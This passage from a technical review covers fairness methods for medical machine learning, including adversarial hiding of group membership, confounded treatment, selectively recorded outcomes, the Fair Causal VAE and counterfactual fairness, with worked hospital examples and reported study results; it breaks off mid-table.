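A model can close a gap between groups by serving the better-off group worse, as when adversarial training on the Adult dataset made a model miss more high-earning men. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and objects to it when the loss to one group does nothing to improve results for the other. If a hospital has 100 places in a home-visit programme, giving fewer to one group leaves more for another, so the loss can have a purpose. But missing a disease in one patient does not usually help a doctor detect it in another.

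*MEDFAIR* (2022), a comparison of fairness methods for medical images, notes that in practice these methods often make results worse for both groups, which conflicts with a doctor's duties to help patients and avoid harming them. It therefore also evaluates models by how well they perform for the worst-off group.

Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off for positive predictions on the Adult dataset to suit each model. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead, the equalized odds gap was 0.39 for the ordinary model and 0.06 for the marginal one. The marginal model's gap was smaller only because it predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 78%, roughly what a model would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone.

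*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes levelling down as an unsolved problem. It recommends reporting the performance of every group, including the advantaged ones, along with the gap and the average. Many of the patient-record studies described earlier reported only gaps and an overall AUROC, so readers cannot tell whether the gaps narrowed because one group's results improved or another's got worse.

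### Reasons to hide the group anyway

Partial hiding avoids some of these problems. On the edema task, Parikh and colleagues found that marginal alignment at about half strength reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02, compared with 0.05 at nearly full strength. It also reduced the parity gap from 0.15 to 0.07 and lowered AUROC by only 0.004, but the calibration gap still rose from 0.01 to 0.06. Partial hiding acts as a mild regulariser, discouraging a network from relying on patterns it does not need. Parikh and colleagues think this may explain why earlier studies reported benefits, since those studies' methods probably failed to remove the attribute completely. Jones and colleagues accept that such regularisation could help when training data are scarce, but doubt that it matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

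A second defence is that parity may be the goal. Zemel and colleagues designed the first fair representations to equalise decisions between groups, and in that setting someone has chosen to accept a loss of accuracy. Jones and colleagues treat this as a separate approach to fairness with its own ethical assumptions, and do not say whether it is legitimate. They object to researchers who adopt the method and then judge it by accuracy.

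A model that satisfies parity can also be more accurate than it looks if the records are wrong. Suppose a disease affects 30% of both groups, but doctors have recorded it in 30% of group 0 and only 18% of group 1. The model's error rates in the two groups must sum to at least 0.12 when measured against the records, but they have no minimum when measured against the patients' true condition. If the disease does affect only 18% of group 1, the minimum of 0.12 applies to the true condition too. The records look the same in both cases, and Jones and Glocker argue that every method for reducing bias has to assume one or the other. The difference between groups is clearly real for breast cancer in women and men, but for a disease that doctors may underdiagnose in one group, deciding which case applies requires medical knowledge from outside the dataset.

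The case for hiding the group is strongest when a data owner cannot control what the recipients do, which is the situation LAFTR addresses. Cerrato and colleagues consider this the only advantage unique to fair representations. An organisation that runs its own model can adjust its cut-offs instead, which they note is provably optimal if it may use the attribute when making predictions. But a data owner needs to remove the attribute almost completely, because a hostile recipient will look for whatever remains. Partial hiding works reasonably well inside a single model but is not enough here. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem suggests that the owner should add randomness to the representation or store each of its numbers with only a few bits, since both can destroy information that an ordinary encoder only hides.

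## Why hiding group membership does not correct for confounded treatment

Even if a data owner produces a representation Z that reveals nothing about a patient's group, the outcomes in the records still reflect whom doctors chose to treat. Correcting for those choices requires comparing treated and untreated patients within each group, and someone who has Z instead of the group cannot do that.

### The estimated benefit returns to 28 points

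In the earlier two-group example, where doctors treated 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a drug that added 10 percentage points to the recovery rate appeared to add 28. Adjusting for A corrected this.

Now suppose the owner gives an analyst Z, T and Y, but not A. The only other information about each patient in this example is the group, so a Z that hides the group must be the same for everybody, or random noise. The analyst can adjust only for Z:

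Σ_z P(Y=1 | T=t, Z=z) P(Z=z)

If Z has a single value, the sum has one term, P(Y=1 | T=t), which is 84% for treated patients and 56% for untreated ones. The estimated benefit is therefore 28 points again. If the drug's side effects made it worthwhile only when the benefit was at least 15 points, the analyst would wrongly recommend it.

The better Z hides the group, the worse the estimate becomes. If Z still allowed a correct guess of the group for 80% of patients in each group, adjusting for that guess would give a benefit of 23 points, compared with 10 for a perfect guess and 28 for a coin toss. Real records contain other features that Z could keep, such as the severity of the illness. Comparing equally ill patients would then remove the confounding by severity. But if group membership also affects treatment and recovery among equally ill patients, confounding by group membership would remain.

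A model that predicts recovery from Z gives every patient a 70% chance. This removes the whole 36-point gap between the groups, although only 6 of those points come from unequal treatment. If half of each group received the drug, 85% of group 0 and 55% of group 1 would recover, so the 70% forecast would match neither group's recovery rate.

### A case where hiding the group does no such harm

Suppose instead that 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover in both groups, while the treatment rates remain 80% and 20%.

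| | Received the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not receive it | Of these, recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 740 (74%) |
| Group 1 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 400 (50%) | 560 (56%) |
| Both groups | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,300 (65%) |

Group membership A affects who gets the drug but has no other effect on recovery, so it is not a confounder. The 18-point gap in recovery between the groups comes entirely from treatment. An analyst who cannot see A correctly estimates that the drug's benefit is 30 points.

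A model that predicts recovery from Z now gives everyone 65%, which is the rate both groups would have if half of each received the drug. A model that used A would forecast 74% for group 0 and 56% for group 1. If a hospital used that model to give priority to patients with better forecasts, it would favour group 0 because doctors had favoured it before. The 65% forecast avoids this, but it is 9 points too low for group 0 and 9 points too high for group 1 until doctors change their practice.

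### The arrows that leave A

The effect of hiding A depends on which arrows leave A in the causal graph. The table adds a third case, in which the recovery rates are the same as in the first example but half of each group receives the drug.

| Arrows from A | True benefit | Benefit estimated without A | Forecast from Z | Recovery if half of each group got the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To treatment only | 30 points | 30 points | 65% | 65% and 65% |
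| To treatment and outcome | 10 points | 28 points | 70% | 85% and 55% |
| To outcome only | 10 points | 10 points | 70% | 85% and 55% |

Jones and Glocker suggest that an expert examine each causal path and decide whether it is fair. The fairest model is then the one that would predict best in a hypothetical dataset without the unfair paths. If only the arrow from A to T is unfair, hiding A gives the right forecast in the first row, but in the other two rows it also removes a difference that would remain under equal treatment.

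An adversary cannot detect whether unequal treatment caused the gap in outcomes. Imagine a second hospital that gives the drug to half of each group. In group 0, 89% of patients recover with the drug and 59% without it. In group 1, 71% recover with it and 41% without it. Overall recovery is again 74% for group 0 and 56% for group 1, so the records of group and outcome match those of the first hospital, where unequal treatment caused the whole gap. LAFTR would train in the same way on both sets of records, although equal treatment would close the gap in the first hospital and leave it unchanged in the second.

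An analyst who also has T can tell these two hospitals apart by comparing recovery rates within each treatment. Other cases are harder, such as the two situations with the same joint statistics that Hardt and colleagues constructed. In one, a score relies partly on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it relies on wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects whether people repay a loan. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that the joint statistics match only through an exact numerical coincidence. Without one, the statistical independences among the variables narrow down the possible causal graphs, though not always to one. Adversarial training does not test for these independences.

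### Equal error rates on outcomes that treatment has changed

The equalized odds adversary receives the recorded outcome as well as Z, but past treatment influenced that outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a school that tutors pupils who might fail an exam. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without help then appears to raise more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed.

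In a simulation of 100,000 cases, both groups had the same 40% risk of a bad outcome without treatment. Treatment cut the risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. A model of the untreated risk had equal error rates in the two groups. A standard correction was then applied that equalises error rates measured against the recorded outcomes. The table gives the false negative rate, calculated from the average score of people who had, or would have had, the bad outcome.

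| | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Recorded outcomes, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes without treatment, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes without treatment, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The correction removed a 0.02 difference in error rate between the groups in the recorded data, but created a 0.06 difference in the outcomes that matter for deciding whom to treat. It raised this error rate for both groups, and more for the group that had received less treatment. Group membership affected only treatment in the simulation, as it did in the case where the common forecast caused no such harm. An encoder that meets demographic parity could therefore be harmless on data where equalized odds causes harm. The experiment adjusted a model's scores and did not train an adversary, but LAFTR's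 equalized odds score has the same target.

Coston and colleagues also prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates on the outcomes expected without treatment only if certain terms balance exactly. They consider this unlikely when people with the same underlying risk receive treatment at different rates.

### Outcomes recorded only for selected people

The records sometimes contain no outcome for people whom an earlier decision-maker did not select. A bank does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital may not know whether an untested patient was ill. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied what happens when a developer equalises error rates using only the selected people and then applies the model to everyone.

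In a hypothetical medical example, each of two groups has 100 sick patients, and a model scores them from 1 to 10, with 10 patients at each score. Doctors test patients in group 0 if they score 3 or more, but patients in group 1 only if they score 7 or more. The records therefore show 80 sick patients in group 0 and 40 in group 1.

With a cut-off of 5 for both groups, the model detects 60 of the 100 sick patients in each group, which is fair. Among recorded cases, however, it appears to detect 75% in group 0 (60 of 80) and 100% in group 1 (40 of 40). A developer who wants equal detection rates of 75% would raise the cut-off for group 1 to 8, so that the model detects 30 of its 40 recorded cases. This correction harms group 1, which doctors tested less, because the model now detects only 30% of all sick patients in that group, compared with 60% in group 0.

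Kallus and Zhou call this pattern a "disparate benefit of the doubt" and prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness disadvantages the same group that the earlier decisions did. In their simulation of loan applications, the corrected policy was always stricter on the disadvantaged group than a policy corrected using all applicants would have been.

They also used records of street stops by the New York police, training a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon. After correction, the model wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group among those the police had stopped. When the researchers reweighted the records to match the city's population, the rate stayed at 11% for white residents but rose to 14% for Black, 15% for Black Hispanic and 20% for white Hispanic residents. The reweighted estimates are rough because the researchers assumed that,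 within a precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled everyone else on the remaining features, which include the officers' reasons for suspicion.

The remedy is inverse probability weighting, using the probability of entering the records instead of the probability of treatment. This requires data on the people left out, and selection must depend only on recorded characteristics. It would not work in the hypothetical example, because doctors tested nobody in group 1 with a score below 7. The weights also depend on A if the earlier decisions did, so someone with only a representation that hides A may be unable to calculate them.

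*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most fair classification methods do not correct for missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using a second model to predict them. It adds that demographic parity avoids this problem because measuring it does not require outcomes.

Medical datasets often record untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) compares 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This does not prove that doctors undertested them, since the groups may have needed tests at different rates. In simulations, the gap in AUROC between groups grew when doctors undertested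 the group at higher risk, but never exceeded 0.01 when they undertested the group at lower risk.

Chang and colleagues suggest that making the groups indistinguishable could reduce such gaps, which is an argument for hiding A. But hiding A would help only partly, because the cases doctors missed would still be missing from the records. Suppose a disease affects 20% of each of two equally large groups, but doctors find every case in group 0 and half the cases in group 1. A model that can tell the groups apart estimates a risk of 20% for group 0 and 10% for group 1. A model that can't tell them apart estimates 15% for everyone, which halves the error for group 1 to 5 percentage points but introduces an error of 5 points for group 0.

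### Using the group first and hiding it afterwards

A defender of hiding the group could reply that an analyst could use group membership A to correct for confounding and hide it only when the model makes predictions or recommends treatment. This works under the usual conditions for adjustment.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, developed such a method for cases where a confounder, such as race, is in the historical data but the final model may not use it. The usual practice is to drop the variable before training. For patients who received treatment t, and with no other features, the resulting error is

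Σₐ P(Y=1 | T=t, A=a) × [P(A=a | T=t) − P(A=a)]

In the first example, this error is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.09 for treated patients. The same calculation gives −0.09 for untreated patients. The difference between the two errors is the 18 points of confounding.

Their alternative has two stages:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome under each treatment from all the confounders, including A. In the example, it predicts recovery rates of 90% and 60% with the drug, and 80% and 50% without it.
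2. Train a second model to predict the first model's estimates from the permitted features only. The example has no permitted features, so the second model averages over the groups and gives 75% with the drug and 65% without it.

The difference is the correct 10 points, and the final model does not use A. A more elaborate version also estimates each person's probability of treatment and uses it to correct errors in the first stage.

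The researchers tested these methods on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. They predicted how likely each case was to be offered services if call workers opened an investigation. The final model excluded race and the allegations made in the call, which were confounders. The mean squared error was 0.290 when they dropped these variables before training, 0.249 with the two-stage method and 0.248 with the more elaborate version. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from race. In simulations with little confounding, dropping the variables sometimes worked best. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, 2026) extends the approach to prediction intervals.

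In *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) train an adversary to hide the sensitive attribute from the rule that recommends a treatment. The models that estimate the outcomes and the past probability of treatment still use the attribute. They tested the method on data from an Oregon programme that offered free health insurance to about 30,000 low-income adults, using a rule that assigned insurance to minimise medical costs. The adversary reduced the correlation between gender and the recommendation from 0.129 to 0.015. The estimated value of the rule fell from 0.137 to 0.130, and fell for both men and women.

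In both schemes, adjustment corrects the confounding, and hiding the attribute A serves a separate aim. Hiding it can still make the predicted benefit of treatment inaccurate for each group. If the drug raised recovery by 20 points in one group and did nothing in the other, a final model without A would predict a benefit of 10 points for everyone. The 2019 causal model of Madras and colleagues instead keeps A as an explicit confounder.

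The reply also does not help the vendor in LAFTR's setting, who receives Z but not A. The owner would have to make the adjustment before releasing the data, and publishing the intermediate values would reveal each patient's group. In the two-group example, a treated patient has a weight of 5 in group 1 and 1.25 in group 0, so anyone with the weights and the treatments could identify every patient's group. The first-stage predictions of 90% and 60% would also reveal it. The owner could safely release only the second-stage estimates, and would therefore need to know in advance which treatment and outcome each vendor wants to study.

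## Modelling the sensitive attribute as a confounder

The two-stage method that Coston and colleagues developed for child welfare calls requires historical records that include every confounder. Patient records often lack some, such as poverty or frailty. The Fair Causal VAE, a causal model that Madras and colleagues published in 2019, tries to correct for both recorded and hidden confounders. It treats the sensitive attribute A as a recorded confounder and estimates a hidden confounder U from proxies.

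### The causal graph

In the Fair Causal VAE's graph, U and A each have arrows into the features X, the treatment T and the outcome Y, and T has an arrow into Y. Each variable is a function of its causes and some random noise ε:

X = f_X(U, A, ε_X)

T = f_T(U, A, ε_T)

Y = f_Y(U, A, T, ε_Y)

The intervention do(T=1) replaces the second equation with T = 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Working out what would happen under a different value of A requires changing A in all three equations.

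X has no arrow into Y because the model treats the recorded features only as proxies. A low blood pressure reading, for example, is a sign of hidden illness and does not itself affect recovery.

The model also assumes that U and A are independent, although socioeconomic status is a likely hidden confounder and differs between racial groups. Madras and colleagues argue that U can represent the part of socioeconomic status that is unrelated to A, while the related part acts through A. The model therefore attributes the effects of any poverty associated with race to race.

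The design extends the causal effect VAE, which *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) introduced to estimate treatment effects from proxies of a hidden confounder. The earlier model does not model a sensitive attribute separately, so race would be one more entry in X. It would help to estimate the hidden confounder U but would have no direct arrows into T and Y.

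### How proxies can stand in for a hidden confounder

A version of the earlier hospital example shows how this is possible. Suppose that group 0 is now fit patients and group 1 is frail patients, that the treatment and recovery rates are the same as before, and that nobody recorded who was frail. The raw comparison again shows a benefit of 28 points instead of 10.

The records contain a nurse's remark on whether each patient looks fit. The remark depends only on frailty and is right for 80% of fit patients and 80% of frail ones. As with the earlier guess of a patient's group, which was also right 80% of the time, adjusting for the remark lowers the estimate only to 23 points.

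An analyst who knew how often the remark is right could do better. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 680 look fit. If F of them really are fit, then

0.8F + 0.2(1,000 − F) = 680

so F = 800. Of the 840 treated patients who recovered, 600 look fit, and the same kind of equation shows that 720 really are. The recovery rate among fit, treated patients is therefore 720 out of 800, or 90%. Repeating these steps fills in the whole table, and adjusting for frailty then gives the correct 10 points. The analyst never learns which individual patients are frail.

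With a second proxy, an analyst can estimate how often the remark is right. Suppose a doctor also judges each patient's fitness, independently of the nurse and with the same accuracy. The nurse and the doctor agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of patients. An analyst who observes 68% agreement can therefore infer 80% accuracy.

This fails if the doctor copies the nurse's remark. The two then agree about every patient, so the analyst concludes that the remark is always right, and the estimated benefit goes back to 23 points.

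Exact methods of this kind exist for simple cases, such as two proxies that are independent given the confounder, with all variables either categorical or normally distributed. The causal effect VAE and its successors are neural network methods meant to do the same with many proxies when the form of the relationships isn't known in advance.

### What the training objective does

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a pair of networks. An encoder turns each record into a range of plausible values for some hidden variables, and a decoder rebuilds the record from values drawn from that range. In the Fair Causal VAE, U is a list of ten numbers, and the model assumes that each follows a standard bell curve across patients. The encoder, written q, receives X and A. Other networks play the parts of the three equations above. Training maximises

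L = E[log p(X | U, A) + log p(T | U, A) + log p(Y | U, A, T) + log p(U) − log q(U | X, A)]

summed over patients, where E is the average over values of U drawn from the encoder's range for that patient.

- The first term rewards U for helping to rebuild the patient's features. It makes U a summary of what the proxies have in common.
- The second rewards U and A for predicting which treatment the patient received.
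- The third rewards U, A and T for predicting the outcome.
- The last two together penalise the encoder when a patient's range of values strays far from the standard bell curve. Without this penalty, the encoder could store each record almost word for word.

The sum is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the records, so raising it tends to make the model fit the data better.

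LAFTR's objective also has terms for reconstructing the features and predicting the outcome. The Fair Causal VAE has a network that predicts the treatment in place of LAFTR's adversary. Predicting the treatment pushes the encoder to keep information about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

The outcome network has four output arms, one for each pair of values of A and T, and the treatment network has two, one for each value of A. During training, each patient's record updates only the arms that match the patient's group and treatment. For example, a treated patient from group 1 trains the outcome arm for A=1 and T=1. After training, the model can run the same patient's U through all four outcome arms. One gives the prediction for the patient's actual group and treatment, and the other three give counterfactual predictions for a different treatment, a different group or both.

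### Three effects

Madras and colleagues use these predictions to estimate three effects for a patient with features x:

- T on Y: E[Y | do(T=1), X=x, A=a] − E[Y | do(T=0), X=x, A=a]
- A on T: E[T | do(A=1), X=x] − E[T | do(A=0), X=x]
- A on Y: E[Y | do(A=1), X=x] − E[Y | do(A=0), X=x]

In the third, the treatment also changes to whatever the patient would have received as a member of the other group. In the original hospital example, with no hidden confounder, the effect of T on Y would be 10 points in each group and the effect of A on T would be −60 points. The effect of A on Y would be −36 points, with −6 from unequal treatment and −30 from the direct arrow. Madras and colleagues suggested using the model to split the effect this way but did not test this.

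They prove that all three effects follow from the joint distribution of U, A, X, T and Y. For the effect of treatment, the formula is

P(Y | do(T=t), X=x, A=a) = Σᵤ P(Y | T=t, A=a, U=u) P(U=u | X=x, A=a)

This adjusts for U, using weights that the encoder estimates from the patient's proxies. The proof assumes that training has recovered the joint distribution, including the part that involves the unobserved U.

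### The test on infant health data

Race can't be randomly assigned in a trial, so Madras and colleagues simulated part of their data to have a known effect of race to check their estimates against. They used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a US trial that gave premature babies with low birth weight intensive child care and home visits. They kept the real features of the babies and mothers, used the mother's race (White or non-White) as the sensitive attribute A, and hid birth weight from the models to serve as the confounder U.

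They then generated treatments and outcomes, so they knew what each child's outcome would be under every combination of A and T. At average birth weight, a child's chance of treatment was 70% in one racial group and 40% in the other. It rose by 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of birth weight. Belonging to the second group also directly raised the outcome score by 6 points.

They compared four kinds of model:

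- a plain network that receives X, A and T and predicts the outcome;
- four separate networks, one for each pair of values of A and T;
- a causal VAE that treats A as an ordinary feature;
- the Fair Causal VAE, in two versions, which differ in whether A helps to rebuild X and infer U.

To make the problem harder, they also removed the two features most closely correlated with birth weight, head size and the number of weeks the baby was premature. The table gives averages over 500 random seeds, using the slightly better version of the Fair Causal VAE, in which A influences only T and Y. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between each child's true and estimated effects. Regret is how far the average outcome falls short of the best possible when the model chooses the treatments. The accuracy gap is the difference between the racial groups in how often the model chooses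 the better treatment. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Measure | Proxies removed | Plain network | Four networks | Causal, A as a feature | Fair Causal VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, T on Y | None | 4.51 | 4.58 | 3.80 | 3.81 |
| Error, A on Y | None | 3.28 | 3.71 | 3.04 | 2.78 |
| Regret | None | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy gap | None | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
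| Error, T on Y | Best two | 6.03 | 5.77 | 5.46 | 5.39 |
| Error, A on Y | Best two | 4.30 | 4.59 | 4.19 | 3.95 |
| Regret | Best two | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy gap | Best two | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.047 |

Most of the improvement over the plain network comes from modelling a hidden confounder, which the other causal model also does. Treating A as a confounder adds little. With the two best proxies removed, it lowers the error in the estimated effect of A on Y from 4.19 to 3.95. Each figure has a standard error of 0.10, so the difference is less than two standard errors if the runs are independent. The gain is clearer with all the proxies, where the error falls from 3.04 to 2.78. For the effect of the drug, which matters most to a doctor, treating A as a confounder gives no gain with all the proxies and hardly any without the best two.

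The models barely differed in their errors in estimating the effect of A on T, which ranged from 0.659 to 0.681. Madras and colleagues suspect that this was an easier problem, but the simulation also limited how well any model could do. It drew each child's treatment at random, so the true effect for one child was the difference between two random draws. Even a model with the exact probabilities would have an error of about 0.66.

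The simulated data also did not match the model's graph. The outcomes depended directly on the recorded features, but the graph has no arrow from X to Y. The simulation also changed a mother's race without changing her other features, although the graph has an arrow from A to X. This may be why the version without that arrow did slightly better. These mismatches make the test harder for the Fair Causal VAE, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether the model recovers the right answer when its assumptions hold.

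### When the hidden confounder stays hidden

Madras and colleagues' main condition is that the data include at least one proxy for each confounder, though not necessarily every confounder itself. If a confounder has no proxy, the estimates can be wrong without the hospital noticing, as with ordinary adjustment. The researchers recommend collecting more proxies and regard the effect of a missing proxy on fairness as an open problem.

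Proxies are not enough if the model cannot use them correctly. In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models*, Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) tested whether the causal effect VAE approaches the right answer as data grows. It did when every variable was normally distributed and the proxies were simple. They also proved that, in this case, a linear version with a one-dimensional hidden variable is correct if training reaches the best solution.

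The model did worse when the true confounder had two values, as with the frail and fit patients above. Its estimates were reasonable but never settled on the right answer, because it assumed that the confounder followed a bell curve. An exact method for two-valued data kept improving as the data grew. A VAE with a two-valued U could also succeed, though its training got stuck on some datasets.

Copied proxies caused a worse problem. When Rissanen and Marttinen added a slightly noisy copy of each proxy, the model's estimate moved to the value obtained by adjusting directly for the proxies, which is 23 points in the hospital example. The objective rewards the model for reconstructing every feature, so a duplicated feature counts twice. The model then uses U to store the proxies themselves instead of the hidden confounder they reflect. Patient records contain many near-copies, such as a diagnosis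 code, the drug for that diagnosis and a note that mentions both.

Giving less weight to the rebuilding term can correct this. In the copied-proxy data, halving the weight gave the right estimate, but lowering it further made the estimate wrong again. At zero, the model did not use the proxies and returned the raw comparison. An analyst with real records cannot tell which weight is right.

They also ran the model on data derived from the same infant health programme, with one real feature hidden as the confounder. The estimate again approached the one from adjusting directly for the proxies, and no single weight reliably corrected it. With images as proxies, one weight gave almost exactly the right answer, but weights twice and one-fifth as large did not.

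Rissanen and Marttinen tested only the causal effect VAE. The Fair Causal VAE also assumes a normal distribution for U and reconstructs X, so it probably has the same weaknesses. Its one advantage is that A is recorded rather than inferred. In a hospital where race, sex or age accounts for most of the confounding, an error in U would do less damage. In the infant health simulation, A shifted the chance of treatment by 30 percentage points, while a one standard deviation change in birth weight shifted it by only 10, so the test favoured a model that handles A well.

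### Whether race can be a cause

Two of the three effects describe what would happen if someone's sensitive attribute were different, and statisticians disagree about whether this means anything for an attribute such as race. Holland (1986) argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. A teacher can coach a student or not, so coaching can cause a good exam result. But Holland takes the claim that a student did well because she is a woman to mean only that women did better than men on average. An experiment could not make her a man, because she would no longer be the same student.

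Madras and colleagues disagree, and regard the effects of immutable attributes as meaningful and especially useful for questions of fairness. They point to two ways of giving such effects a content that an experimenter could accept:

- VanderWeele and Robinson interpret the effect of race as the effect of changing other things that are related to race and that someone could change. In a reply to commentators, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, explain that this requires no imagined change to race itself. They add that the meaning of a race effect depends on whether the analysis controls for socioeconomic status early or later in life.
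- Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of parts. A researcher could vary some of them, such as the neighbourhood a person lives in, even though nobody can vary the whole.

Another approach replaces the trait with other people's perception of it. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that this gives the "treatment" a clear starting time, such as the moment a doctor first sees a patient, so anything recorded earlier can count as an existing characteristic of the patient. Perception can also be studied in experiments. The epidemiology commentary *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes studies that randomly vary the stated race of fictitious patients and compare the diagnoses or treatments that clinicians choose. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann,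 in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, criticise replacing race with perceived race. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgement, because the conditions for inferring a cause often fail for race.

How the dispute matters to a hospital depends on the arrow. Holland could accept the effect of T on Y, because it concerns a change of treatment and the analyst only compares patients within each group. His *Causation and Race* (2003) gives race this kind of role, as something that can alter the effect of an intervention. The effect of A on T is close to what the studies with fictitious patients measure, if the question is how doctors respond to a patient's apparent race.

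The effect of A on Y is the hardest to interpret. In the Fair Causal VAE, it combines everything associated with race that is not in U, including poverty, earlier care and discrimination outside the hospital. It may reflect a real disadvantage, but it does not identify a policy that would remove it.

### Counterfactual fairness in hospital records

Researchers have used such models to define fairness for individual patients. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues called a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. To check this, one infers the person's U from their data, changes A in the equations, and computes the new features and prediction.

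*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that averages the predictions for the actual person and their counterfactual, weighting each by how common its group is. In the original hospital example, this would predict recovery for 75% of patients with the drug and 65% without it, whatever their group, which are the same rates that adjustment gave. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness is demographic parity among people with the same value of a hidden variable. A counterfactually fair risk score, like one that satisfies demographic parity, therefore cannot reflect a disease being more common in one group among people who are otherwise alike.

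Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, changed the definition for this reason. Their criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, is a version of equalized odds for single patients:

P(Ŷ_{A←a} | X=x, Y_{A←a}=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} | X=x, Y_{A←a′}=y, A=a)

The subscript A←a′ marks the value that a variable would have if the patient belonged to group a′. If a woman and her male counterpart would both stay in hospital for over a week, the model must give them the same risk. If the man would have gone home earlier, the two risks may differ.

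The researchers applied the criterion to 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital, using 368,117 yes-or-no features from their earlier records. The outcomes were a stay of at least seven days, which 20% of patients had, and death in hospital, which 2.3% had. They trained a VAE, modelled partly on the Fair Causal VAE, to generate each patient's counterparts in the other groups. They then trained a risk model on real and simulated patients, penalising it for assigning different risks to a patient and a counterpart who had the same outcome.

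The table shows the results with race as the sensitive attribute. The inconsistency is the average size of the penalty before multiplying by the penalty strength.

| Penalty strength | Long stay, AUROC | Long stay, inconsistency | Death, AUROC | Death, inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.851 | not measured | 0.893 | not measured |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
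| 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

For long stays, the penalty removed almost all the inconsistency with little loss of performance. Without the penalty, the model predicted a higher risk of a long stay for Black patients, on average, than for their simulated counterparts of other races with the same outcome. For deaths, the penalty greatly reduced AUROC. The penalised models had Brier scores between 0.0228 and 0.0254, compared with 0.0206 for the ordinary network. Those scores are no better than predicting a 2.3% risk for every patient, which would score about 0.0225.

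The VAE in this study includes a constraint that pushes U towards the same distribution in every group. LAFTR's adversary for demographic parity is also meant to produce this marginal invariance. But the purpose is different here, because the model still receives A as a separate input and can use the group even if U contains no information about it.

Fairness is measured only against the simulated counterparts. Pfohl and colleagues warn that another causal model could fit the same records and generate different counterparts, so a predictor that looks fair in their model may be unfair in reality. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) adds that most penalties in this field are proxies that do not enforce counterfactual fairness exactly.

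Their causal graph also has no treatment variable. U and A affect X and Y, and those arrows include the effects of whatever doctors did. If Black patients stayed longer because their care was slower, the model would treat the longer stay as part of each patient's outcome, and it could predict a longer stay for them than for a counterpart who went home sooner and still meet the criterion. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination can corrupt the labels, and that predicting those labels more accurately can then add to the discrimination.

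Liu, Li and Yu (2022) used a hidden confounder more simply in *Mitigating Health Disparities in EHR via Deconfounder*. Their model, PriMeD, first trains a VAE to infer the confounder, U, from a patient's features and sensitive attributes, giving more weight to patients with rarer attributes. A second network then predicts the outcome from the features, the attributes and U. They tested it on intensive-care records and on two sets of joint-replacement records, covering 96,441 hip operations and 156,292 knee operations.

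| Intensive-care deaths | Ordinary network | PriMeD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| AUROC gap, White and non-White patients | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| AUROC gap, public and private insurance | 0.016 | 0.011 |

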